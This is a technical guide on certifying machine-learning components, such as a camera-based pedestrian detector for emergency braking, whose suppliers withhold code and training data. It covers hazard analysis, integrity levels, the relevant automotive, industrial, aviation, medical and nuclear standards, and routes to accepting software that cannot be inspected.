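# Certifying machine-learning components whose suppliers withhold their internals

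## What it means to certify a component whose internals are withheld

Safety certification is a formal judgement that the evidence for a product's safety is good enough for a stated use. Regulators and specialist inspection bodies have made such judgements for decades about brakes, flight controls and reactor instruments. The makers of these products now want to use machine-learning components, which are programs that learn their behaviour from training examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They often buy these components from a supplier who keeps the code, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret, but the maker still has to show that the finished product is safe.

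Suppose a carmaker buys a camera-based pedestrian detector for an automatic emergency brake. The supplier delivers an encrypted program and a data sheet. For each camera image, the program outputs a list of people, with a position and a confidence score for each. The data sheet gives a detection rate of 99.5% for pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight. The supplier discloses nothing about the images used to measure that rate, and the contract forbids the carmaker to reverse-engineer the program.

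Four parties have duties here, and each has to know something different. The supplier has to know the conditions in which its detector does badly, tell the buyer about them honestly, and give notice of every later change. The carmaker is the integrator, the company that builds the component into a product and answers for the product's safety. It has to know how the detector fails, because only the carmaker knows how the brakes will respond, but it doesn't need to know how the detector finds people. An assessor, independent of the developers, judges whether the safety evidence is sufficient, and so has to know where each piece of evidence came from and who had a reason to make it look better than it was. The regulator decides what may go on the road or into the air, and so has to know that the product meets the law and which company answers for it if it doesn't.

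How much a regulator sees depends on who is applying. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a paper on the network's design, training data, training procedure and test results, and the company and the agency agreed on a way to show compliance. Collins could provide all of this because the function was its own. A firm that had bought the same network as an encrypted program could not have described the training data or procedure.

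### Undisclosed and opaque

Two separate obstacles keep the carmaker from understanding the pedestrian detector. It is both undisclosed and opaque, and the phrase "black box" does not distinguish the two. A component is undisclosed when the supplier will not show its code, weights or training data. The supplier withholds them for commercial reasons, so a new contract could remove this obstacle. A model is opaque when its workings are hard to understand even for someone with full access, including the supplier. An ordinary brake controller delivered as compiled code is undisclosed but not opaque, since its developers can point to the lines that do each job. A neural network is still opaque when anyone can download its weights.

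Even if the supplier hands over the weights, the carmaker gains less than it might expect. Nobody can read the weights of a deep network as one reads code, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, so nobody can link a requirement directly to the part of the network that fulfils it. Code coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, is also uninformative for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure it because code that no test has reached may hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can score 100%.

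Disclosure still helps, and the training data are probably more useful than the weights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. An engineer with the training pictures could have counted the snowy ones and anticipated the problem. With the weights, the engineer could run an explanation tool that marks which parts of an image drove the answer. With only the running program, the engineer could still paste the same dog onto snow and onto grass and compare the answers, which works well if someone thinks to test for snow. Engineers call evidence from outside behaviour alone black-box evidence. Grey-box evidence also draws on design documents, and white-box evidence draws on the code or weights.

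### Three analyses

The integrator's work starts with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system's behaviour could lead to harm. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the brakes stay off. If it reports one who isn't there, the car may brake hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. If it reports a real one half a second late, a car at 50 km/h has travelled another seven metres. The carmaker can work out these consequences without knowing the internals, but it has to rely on the supplier or its own tests to find the causes. The National Academies include both the causes and the consequences of component failures in hazard analysis, which they put first among eight steps of a functional safety assessment (functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly).

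An integrity level grades how much confidence a safety function needs, and so how rigorous the evidence must be. IEC 61508, the general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has automotive levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest. In aviation, level A is the strictest. The level depends on the hazards of the function, under rules that differ between sectors. A detector that needs a high level in an emergency brake needs none when it counts shoppers at a door. The third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component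 achieves. "SIL 2 capable" on a data sheet describes the component and does not establish that SIL 2 is enough for a particular brake.

Analysis of performance limitations deals with harm from a component that has not malfunctioned. A performance limitation is a shortfall in what the component can do, such as failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. The low sun is the triggering condition, which turns the shortfall into hazardous behaviour. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers malfunctions but not nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers performance limitations. Most of the danger from a detector comes from these limitations, and the detection rate on the data sheet is little help in assessing them. A rate of 99.5% means one miss in 200. If the misses are spread randomly over a camera's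 30 images a second, the detector loses a given pedestrian for a single image about every seven seconds, and the braking software can compensate for the miss. But the rate would be the same for a detector that finds 199 of 200 pedestrians in every image and always misses the one who is crouching to tie a shoe.

### What a certificate covers

"Certified" on a data sheet can mean several things. Some certificates cover a management system, the way a company organises its work. ISO/IEC 42001 is such a standard for companies that develop or use AI. Commercial certification bodies audit against it, and ISO itself issues no certificates. Other certificates cover a development process. Parts of ISO 26262, for example, are process requirements that let a company demonstrate its capability in functional safety. Certificates can also cover components. Developers can reuse components built to IEC 61508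 across sectors, and bodies such as the TÜVs, the German technical inspection companies, frequently assess them, according to the consultancy Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). For finished products, a public authority usually issues the certificate, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for aircraft, or a type-approval authority for cars in Europe. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles.

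One of these certificates cannot substitute for another. A company with an exemplary management system can still ship a detector that misses children. A component certificate is more relevant, but it holds only for the conditions the assessor considered, so the carmaker has to check that its own camera mounting, speeds and roads fall within them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies give UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach, in which every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. The stated use includes an operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the component should work. Without an operating domain, nobody could test the claim that the detector finds pedestrians,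 because any miss could be dismissed as outside the intended conditions. Certifying an undisclosed component therefore depends on whether an assessor will accept a safety case that relies on some facts the integrator has never seen.

### What machine learning changes

Assessors have long accepted undisclosed conventional software, but trained networks are harder to trace to requirements. Approval of aviation software rests on this traceability. Developers link the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. When a supplier withholds ordinary source code, the buyer cannot follow those links, but an assessor under a secrecy agreement could. In a trained network, the links do not extend to the weights. Two standards bodies, the American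 SAE International and the European EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, which is now writing an aviation standard for machine learning. Its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), state that people cannot directly understand a learned design or trace it to functional needs.

According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between known examples will get an answer between theirs. For example, the supplier may have pictures of wheelchair users on dry days and of walkers in the rain, and must hope that these cover a wheelchair user in the rain. Secrecy harms the buyer more here than it does with ordinary software, where a supplier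 can hand over the full requirements and keep the source. The nearest thing to a full specification of a learned detector is its training set, which the supplier withholds as a trade secret.

Updates can also undermine the evidence used to certify a component. Developers often start from a pre-trained general-purpose model and fine-tune it for the task, which changes its weights. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that this makes all earlier proofs and validations obsolete. That may be slightly overstated, since old test results still show where to look for problems. But the evidence applies only to the exact set of weights that was assessed, so if a supplier improves the detector's night vision without telling the carmaker, the carmaker receives a component that nobody has assessed.

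Full disclosure would not solve these problems. The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Even keeping the car inside its operating domain can depend on imperfect perception if the system that checks for fog also uses a camera and a learned model.

The two big aviation regulators ask for different evidence, and a buyer without the internals can produce more of what the FAA proposes than of what EASA asks for. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as documented evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, with a record running from the raw data to the deployed model. Only the supplier can produce that. The FAA has worried that the draft aviation standard focuses on the development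 process at the expense of the finished model, and has proposed properties for applicants to demonstrate, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A buyer with a running copy and good test images can measure the error and the sensitivity, but cannot assess the coverage of data it has never seen. EASA also excludes machine learning, for now, from items at levels A and B, and neither regulator relaxes its requirements when the network is only one part of a larger system.

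### The standards in December 2026

The long-established standards predate the problem, and the ones written for machine learning are mostly unfinished or have less authority than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish guidance before full agreement exists. In October 2026 ISO registered a project to write the general requirements of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. For other industries, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it contains information rather than binding requirements. The TS 22440 series will add requirements under the same title, and its third part will give examples. A revision of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, has also begun and is at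 the working-draft stage. In aviation, EUROCAE's committee page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft.

| Standard | Sector | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | All industries | Safety functions in electronics and software | 2010 edition current; IEC closed voting on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Hazards from malfunctions | 2018 edition current; ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of a new Part 8 on 14 October 2026 |
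| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Hazards from performance limitations and gaps in specification | 2022 edition current; revision at working-draft stage since July 2026 (ISO) |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Safety of AI elements | Published December 2024; ISO lists it for revision |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All industries | AI in and around safety functions | Published January 2024 (ISO/IEC) |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | Requirements on the same subject | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC) |
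| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | Development and assurance of machine-learning systems | Draft; EUROCAE aims to publish by 31 December 2026 |

Some of these dates will slip. When the aviation committee presented its slides, it was aiming for June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from SAE International's first ballot to work through. The first issue will go no higher than level C. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* estimates that the new IEC 61508 will appear in early 2027. A carmaker buying a detector today can mostly ignore the ballot on ISO 26262, because the draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out. The carmaker's contract with the supplier should name the 2018 edition.

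## Analyse the hazards at the component's boundary and set the integrity level

A carmaker can begin its hazard analysis before the supplier has disclosed anything, because the first half of the work concerns the car. In the example, the pedestrian detector sends its list of people to the carmaker's emergency braking software 30 times a second. The software works out whether anyone on the list is in the car's path and, if a collision is close, applies the brakes without waiting for the driver, who remains responsible for the driving throughout. The carmaker can examine everything that happens after the list arrives, but not how the detector produces it.

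### Failures of the output

Engineers search for failures at such a boundary with guidewords, which are short prompts such as "late" or "too much" that they apply to each function in turn. The method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and its standard, IEC 61882, suggests eleven guidewords that analysts can adapt. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, used seven on an ordinary car brake, in a study for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Six suit a detector:

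| Guideword | What the detector puts out | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | No entry for a person in the lane | Leaves the brakes off |
| False | An entry for a person who isn't there | Brakes hard for nothing |
| Misplaced | A person on the pavement appears in the lane, or the reverse | Brakes for nothing, or leaves the brakes off |
| Late | A correct entry, half a second after it was due | Brakes too late |
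| Flickering | An entry that comes and goes between images | Brakes in jerks, or never |
| Overconfident | A score of 0.97 for a drifting plastic bag | Brakes hard for an object it should have ignored |

The carmaker can quantify several of these rows. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres. If a pedestrian is that far ahead and the detector reports them half a second late, the car hits them at about 38 km/h instead of stopping just short.

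The hazard from flickering detections depends on the carmaker's own design. Suppose the braking software acts only after the detector reports a pedestrian in five images in a row, so that one false detection cannot trigger the brakes. A detector that misses the pedestrian in every fifth image still finds the person 80% of the time, but the car never brakes. Requiring detections in only four out of five images would fix this. The supplier could hardly have foreseen the problem, since it doesn't know the braking rule.

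The NHTSA guideword "locked function" suggests a seventh failure. The detector might freeze and keep sending an old list, which looks valid to the receiving software.

All these failures lead to two vehicle-level hazards. Either the car brakes hard for no reason, or it fails to brake in time for a person.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment for each hazard. The analysts combine the hazard with driving situations, rate each combination on three scales, look up the ASIL in a table and keep the highest result. Becker and colleagues worked with 201 situations, which they built from speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians. The three scales are:

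- Severity (S0 to S3) is the harm to people if the accident happens. S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how likely the car is to be in the situation. E1 is a very low probability and E4 a high one, such as a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
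- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how well the driver or other people nearby can still prevent the harm. C1 means simply controllable, C2 normally controllable, and C3 difficult or impossible to control.

The analysts assume that the failure has occurred and rate how bad it would be. They can finish the rating without the detector's internals because none of the scales measures how likely the detector is to fail.

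Take unwanted hard braking on a busy motorway with a lorry close behind. The lorry could crush the car, so severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in traffic, so exposure is E4. Most following drivers would brake or steer in time, so controllability is C2. These ratings are illustrative, and a real analysis would need evidence for each one. The table then gives ASIL C:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
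|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | **C** | D |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary quality processes are enough and no ASIL applies. Each entry in the table depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower is QM. Here the total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which gives ASIL C.

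A disagreement over a single class therefore changes the result by a full level, and such disagreements occur. Becker and colleagues rated unintended deceleration ASIL D for the brake system as a whole. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, one of their analysts chose C2 and another chose C3 for the same situation at motorway speed, and they never agreed. An assessor who thinks few drivers would avoid the suddenly braking car will insist on C3, which raises the example to ASIL D. The carmaker can collect evidence by having ordinary drivers on a test track follow a car that brakes for no reason.

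The carmaker can also change the product. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a simple limit on steering force deals with the uncontrollable failures of a lane-keeping system. The driver can handle the remaining failures, which usually rate only QM. The paper comes from BMW, the safety consultancy exida and two partners, and sets out the method behind the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. A limit on automatic braking would help the carmaker in the same way, but it would also weaken the braking when a pedestrian really is there.

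The last step is to write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall not brake above comfort level when its path is clear", and assign it the hazard's ASIL. Requirements that the carmaker derives from the goal inherit its ASIL, unless the carmaker splits the ASIL between independent elements. Under the five-image rule, one requirement on the detector would be that it never reports a non-existent person in the car's path for five images in a row. That requirement is at ASIL C and contains nothing the supplier would need to keep secret.

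### What the level demands of software

IEC 61508 defines each safety integrity level (SIL) by a numerical range. The range is for dangerous failures per hour if the function is in continuous or frequent use, and for the average probability of failure on demand if the function acts less than about once a year, as an emergency shutdown does.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
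|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Even the weaker end of SIL 3 allows only one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous running.

Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware, because parts wear out and databases record how often. ISO 26262 also sets limits on random hardware failures for each ASIL. Werling and colleagues point out that no statistical method of proving a failure rate for software is broadly accepted. The standards therefore prescribe development and testing methods that have worked in past projects, and require more rigour at higher levels.

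The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 recommended independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors at ASIL C and highly recommended it at ASIL D, so the argument over C2 and C3 could decide whether somebody has to build a second, independent channel. For an undisclosed component, an ASIL target is largely a list of things the supplier should have done during development, which the carmaker cannot do afterwards to an encrypted program.

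A numerical target is still useful alongside the ASIL, and BMW's method shows how to derive one. It multiplies four quantities:

rate of injury = rate of the situation × probability of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

In one of its examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that has stopped half in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving, or 0.02 times an hour. If the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, and a tenth of the collisions are fatal, so a system that never reacted would cause 0.002 fatal accidents an hour. If the limit for this situation is 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents an hour, the system may fail to react at most once in two million encounters.

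The same situation looks milder in the ASIL table, where its ratings of S3, E2 and C3 give ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels. But one failure in two million encounters, at 0.02 encounters an hour, is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. BMW's figures are invented for illustration, and the two scales were never meant to be converted into each other. Still, a carmaker that specified only "ASIL B" would tell its supplier very little about how often the detector may miss.

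### When nothing has broken

If the detector misses a pedestrian because a memory fault erased its list, the miss falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. If the detector runs exactly as trained and still misses a pedestrian crouching to tie a shoe, the miss falls under ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe.

False braking can also happen without a fault. The definitions in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) include the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle and brakes.

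Werling and colleagues note that a programming error, a flipped bit in memory and a misclassified image can all cause the same false braking, and they deliberately leave causes out of the hazard analysis. The buyer of a detector whose internals are withheld has little choice but to do the same, because it usually cannot tell from a recorded miss whether something broke. It should therefore carry out one analysis of the car's behaviour and apply both standards to the result.

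Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 doesn't assign the hazard an ASIL. Instead, if the hazardous event could injure someone and the people involved might fail to control it, the carmaker has to set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and show that the car meets it. The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour.

### Components classed as QM

Missed pedestrians show why this difference matters. A carmaker could argue that a person seldom steps out in front of a given car (E2) and that the driver is watching the road and can brake (C1). With S3, the total is 6, which is QM. The carmaker could add that a car without automatic braking would have hit the pedestrian anyway. Both arguments are open to some doubt, because automatic braking is meant for moments when the driver has not reacted, and drivers who trust it may pay less attention. But if the arguments are accepted,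 the purchasing department will see "QM" beside the detector and may ask the supplier for no safety evidence.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue against this habit in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They work at Qualcomm, which supplies chips and software for driver assistance. Their case studies concern low-level perception, the early processing that finds lane markings, objects and road types in raw sensor data. They work through one of these case studies in full.

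In that case, a car offers hands-off driving only on motorways. While it is travelling on an ordinary road close to a motorway, the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The paper rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings call for an assessment of the remaining risk. Exposure plays no part in that decision, so a hazard cannot be left out of that assessment merely because the situation is uncommon.

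The authors assume, for the sake of the example, that the remaining risk is too high, so the case shows that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how often this happens. They then derive requirements for the perception software. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires a confidence score at least five times a second, which makes at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If every score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits at least 1,800 errors in that time, but the first requirement also limits them to one. A buyer's contract for a pedestrian detector therefore has to state whether errors are counted per image, per pedestrian or per journey.

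### Looking for causes

Once the carmaker knows which behaviours are dangerous, it has to identify what could cause them. Three methods are in common use, and they differ in how much information they require about the detector's internals.

Failure-mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. Becker and colleagues list its steps: name each function, its failure modes and their effects, then the causes, the likelihood of each cause, the existing safeguards, and the chance that the safeguards will detect the failure. They stopped after the causes because they were studying a generic brake and had no design data for the remaining steps. The carmaker cannot complete even the causes step. It can list "too few training images of wheelchair users" as a possible cause of a miss, but only the supplier knows whether the training data had too few.

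A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works down to the events that could cause it: the detector misses the person, the braking software ignores the detection, or the brakes fail. Analysts continue until they reach basic events with known probabilities, then combine these to get the probability of the top event. The carmaker can develop the branches for its own software and brakes, but the detector remains a single box at the end of a branch. Testing the detector can provide a probability for that box, but Werling and colleagues warn that a single figure can be misleading because performance errors, unlike random hardware failures, vary with the weather and the movements of other road users. The probability of a miss at dusk in the rain may be far from the average.

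System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead of parts. Analysts draw the system as a control loop and look for unsafe control actions. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019), in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, applied the method to emergency braking in a driverless car. They list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which translate easily to the example:

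- The software gives no braking command when a person is in the path.
- It gives one when the path is clear.
- It gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops braking too soon or goes on for too long.

Their loop consists of a controller, the brakes, the vehicle and the sensors, and omits their inner workings. After several revisions, they concluded that more detail at this stage would add nothing. The detector provides feedback in such a loop. If it misses a person, the braking software wrongly treats the road as empty, and the carmaker can ask what else in the car might correct that error.

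STPA also identifies many causes outside the component. Becker and colleagues used it to find 159 unsafe control actions in their hydraulic brake system and 722 factors that could cause them. Of these, 362 were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle, and 51 were software errors. The proportions may differ for a neural network, and the counts don't show which causes are likely. But a carmaker can investigate the corresponding outside causes for a camera without the supplier's help. ISO 21448 mentions two of them, vibration from a poor mounting and the optical properties of the windscreen.

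| Method | What it needs from inside the detector | What the carmaker can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts, causes of failure and their likelihoods | Functions, output failures and effects |
| Fault tree | Structure, and probabilities for basic events | All branches except the detector's |
| STPA | Nothing for the unsafe commands; design details for some causes | Unsafe commands, and causes in the rest of the car |

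STPA is therefore the best starting point for an undisclosed component, though it does not produce failure rates. According to its *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is still examining whether STPA evidence could replace traditional diversity, which means using differently designed equipment so that one flaw cannot disable all of it.

Without access to the detector's internals, the carmaker can still determine the effects of each output failure, the three ratings, the ASIL and the safety goals. However, it cannot identify the causes inside the detector or estimate their likelihoods, and it cannot be sure that its list of failure modes is complete.

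The loss of completeness is the easiest to underestimate. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that learned components have no special failure modes, since any fault shows up as a wrong output for some input. This is right for a single image, and it is why a short list of guidewords can cover so much. But outsiders cannot list every way errors might cluster. The program might halve its image rate when its chip overheats, or miss everyone in a reflective jacket at once. The carmaker's table already includes "late" and "missed", but the carmaker has no reason to test with a hot chip or a road crew unless the supplier mentions the problem.

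### Whether a learned component can have an ASIL

Engineers disagree about whether an ASIL means anything for a trained model, partly because they do not always separate assigning a level from achieving it. The carmaker can assign ASIL C to the requirement that the model not detect pedestrians who aren't there, because the level follows from what the car would do after a false detection. It is much harder to say what a supplier must do for a neural network to achieve ASIL C.

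When ISO 26262 was still in its first edition, Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo reviewed the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which cover individual software units. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained model. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes helps people read code, but a network has no variable names. Most of the techniques that carried over unchanged were black-box tests, which a buyer can also run. But the highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly for the lower ASILs.

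More fundamentally, they objected that ISO 26262 expects developers to specify a component fully and check it against the specification, but perhaps nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Developers can write partial specifications, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, and use these to reject some false detections. For high ASILs, they doubted that more training data alone could make errors rare enough, and recommended redundancy. They did not want to exclude machine learning from cars, and proposed that the standard require developers to achieve the purpose of each technique, such as clarity, instead of requiring the technique itself. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one to components trained on labelled examples.

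ISO/PAS 8800 has since filled part of the gap. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), conventional software that prepares the data stays under ISO 26262, even inside an AI system, while the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800. But *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, observes that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL. Werling and colleagues add that its methods do not vary with the integrity level, so developers of ASIL A and ASIL D detectors get the same advice. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) calls compliance at high ASILs, such as ASIL D for automated-driving perception, a major hurdle. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a more recent survey of the standards, concludes that they still do not fully cover the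 weaknesses of deep networks.

CARIAD proposes adding three phases to the development process, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it, and testing the result of each phase for properties such as robustness. A component tested with more effective methods receives a higher ASIL. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the scheme. It follows the logic of IEC 61508, but it bases the level on how thorough the testing is and sets no limit on how many errors may remain. A buyer would also need the supplier's records of all three phases.

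Werling and colleagues at BMW treat faults separately from performance. They object that ISO 26262 expects developers to correct every error they find, which they consider unachievable for perception. No current system can find every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, and intensive testing will always turn up exceptions. In their example, the requirements on the whole emergency-braking channel, including its neural networks, carry ASIL B, and the developers use the methods for that level against programming and hardware faults. The developers accept that the networks will sometimes miss objects, measure how often this happens, and calculate whether the car as a whole is still safe enough.

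BMW's approach is more convincing because it requires only what a network can deliver, and because a regulator has approved a car developed under it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) also provides a published example for the carmaker's own function, a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency brake. But BMW's calculation requires a good understanding of where the uncertainties in the system lie, which BMW calls a grey-box view, and a buyer with only an encrypted program and a data sheet doesn't have that understanding.

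If a supplier claims ASIL C on its data sheet, the carmaker should ask which part the claim covers. For the processor and the conventional software around the network, the claim has an established meaning and an assessor can check it. For the network, it means only that the supplier applied a method of its own choice. The carmaker needs the name of that method and error rates for each of the output failures in the carmaker's own table.

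## Choose a route to acceptance for software that cannot be inspected

The carmaker now knows what its pedestrian detector must not do and how much rigour each requirement needs, which is ASIL C for false braking. But it cannot inspect the detector's software, which a supplier wrote. Makers of safety equipment have bought conventional software on these terms for decades, and several standards include a route to accepting it. Each route replaces inspection of the code with other evidence, such as records of past use or an audit of the supplier. The carmaker has to find out which of these substitutes still work for a neural network.

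### Routes in the industrial, car and medical standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has three routes for software that existed before the project began:

- Compliant development (Route 1S) is for software that the supplier developed to IEC 61508 from the start. The integrator receives a safety manual, which states what the software does and the conditions for using it. A certification body usually reviews the development records.
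- Proven in use (Route 2S) relies on operating history. The software must have a restricted and clearly specified function. The records must show that earlier use was close enough to the new use, and that dangerous faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.
- Assessment of non-compliant development (Route 3S) is for software that the supplier developed to some other standard, or to none. The evidence has to include a precise specification for the new application, design documents, and systematic tests and reviews of all parts of the design and code. It must also show that functions the integrator doesn't need can do no harm.

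Route 3S requires someone to see the code, though not necessarily the integrator. Only the proven-in-use route is possible without the supplier's development records.

ISO 26262 has two routes, both in Part 8. One, qualification of a software component, suits products such as a purchased mathematics library. The carmaker needs a specification, a list of known errors, and tests that cover every requirement in normal operation and under failure. The tests must reveal no error that would violate a safety requirement. Measuring code coverage is compulsory only at ASIL D, so at ASIL C the carmaker could, in theory, qualify a component through black-box tests alone.

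The other route in ISO 26262 is a proven-in-use argument, which counts hours in service. At ASIL C, the component must have run for about 120 million hours without an observable incident that could have violated a safety goal. ASIL D requires 1.2 billion hours. At 400 hours per car per year, 300,000 cars would reach the ASIL C total in one year, which is feasible for a popular part.

A supplier with many customers can also develop a "safety element out of context". It assumes a set of requirements and an ASIL, and each carmaker checks those assumptions against its own car. ISO 26262 provides for the two companies to share technical information. *COTS Digital Devices in Safety Critical Industries* (Butler, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019; COTS means commercial off-the-shelf), a survey of several sectors for a Swedish energy research programme, found that in practice car suppliers have traditionally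 delivered black boxes with test results to show that they met the contract. It also found that carmakers increasingly expect to see the development process and perhaps the software itself.

The medical standard, IEC 62304, requires the least from the supplier. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for software that wasn't developed for medical use or that lacks adequate development records. The device maker must identify the exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the device maker must also specify what the software has to do and what hardware it needs, and review the supplier's published list of known bugs. The supplier doesn't have to disclose anything else. When assessing risk, the device maker must assume that the software will fail, so the rest of the device has to keep people safe.

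| Route | What the supplier discloses | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, compliant development | Safety manual | Integrator |
| | Full development records | Certification body or assessor |
| IEC 61508, proven in use | Versions, operating hours, failures, conditions of use | Integrator and assessor |
| IEC 61508, assessment of non-compliant development | Design documents, code, test and review records | Assessor, and sometimes the integrator |
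| ISO 26262, component qualification | Specification and known errors; code coverage at ASIL D | Integrator |
| ISO 26262, proven in use | Service hours, incidents and changes | Integrator and assessor |
| IEC 62304, unknown provenance | Version and published bug list | Device maker |

### Smart devices in British nuclear plants

The British nuclear industry has the best-developed practice for accepting undisclosed software. Its operators need to replace ageing analogue instruments, and for many of these, manufacturers now make only digital replacements. These "smart devices" are sensors, relays and controllers with a built-in microprocessor. The user can adjust a few settings but cannot reprogram the device. Nuclear operators buy few of them, so they have little commercial power over manufacturers who regard the software as a valuable secret.

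The operator, not the manufacturer, has to justify each device to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors with the reference NS-TAST-GD-046, starts from a sceptical assumption. Unless the operator makes a robust case, it can claim only that a computer-based system fails in about three out of ten demands. A better claim needs a case with two parts, which ONR calls legs:

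- Production excellence concerns the supplier's work. The operator has to show that the supplier followed accepted design practice, had a modern quality management system and tested every function.
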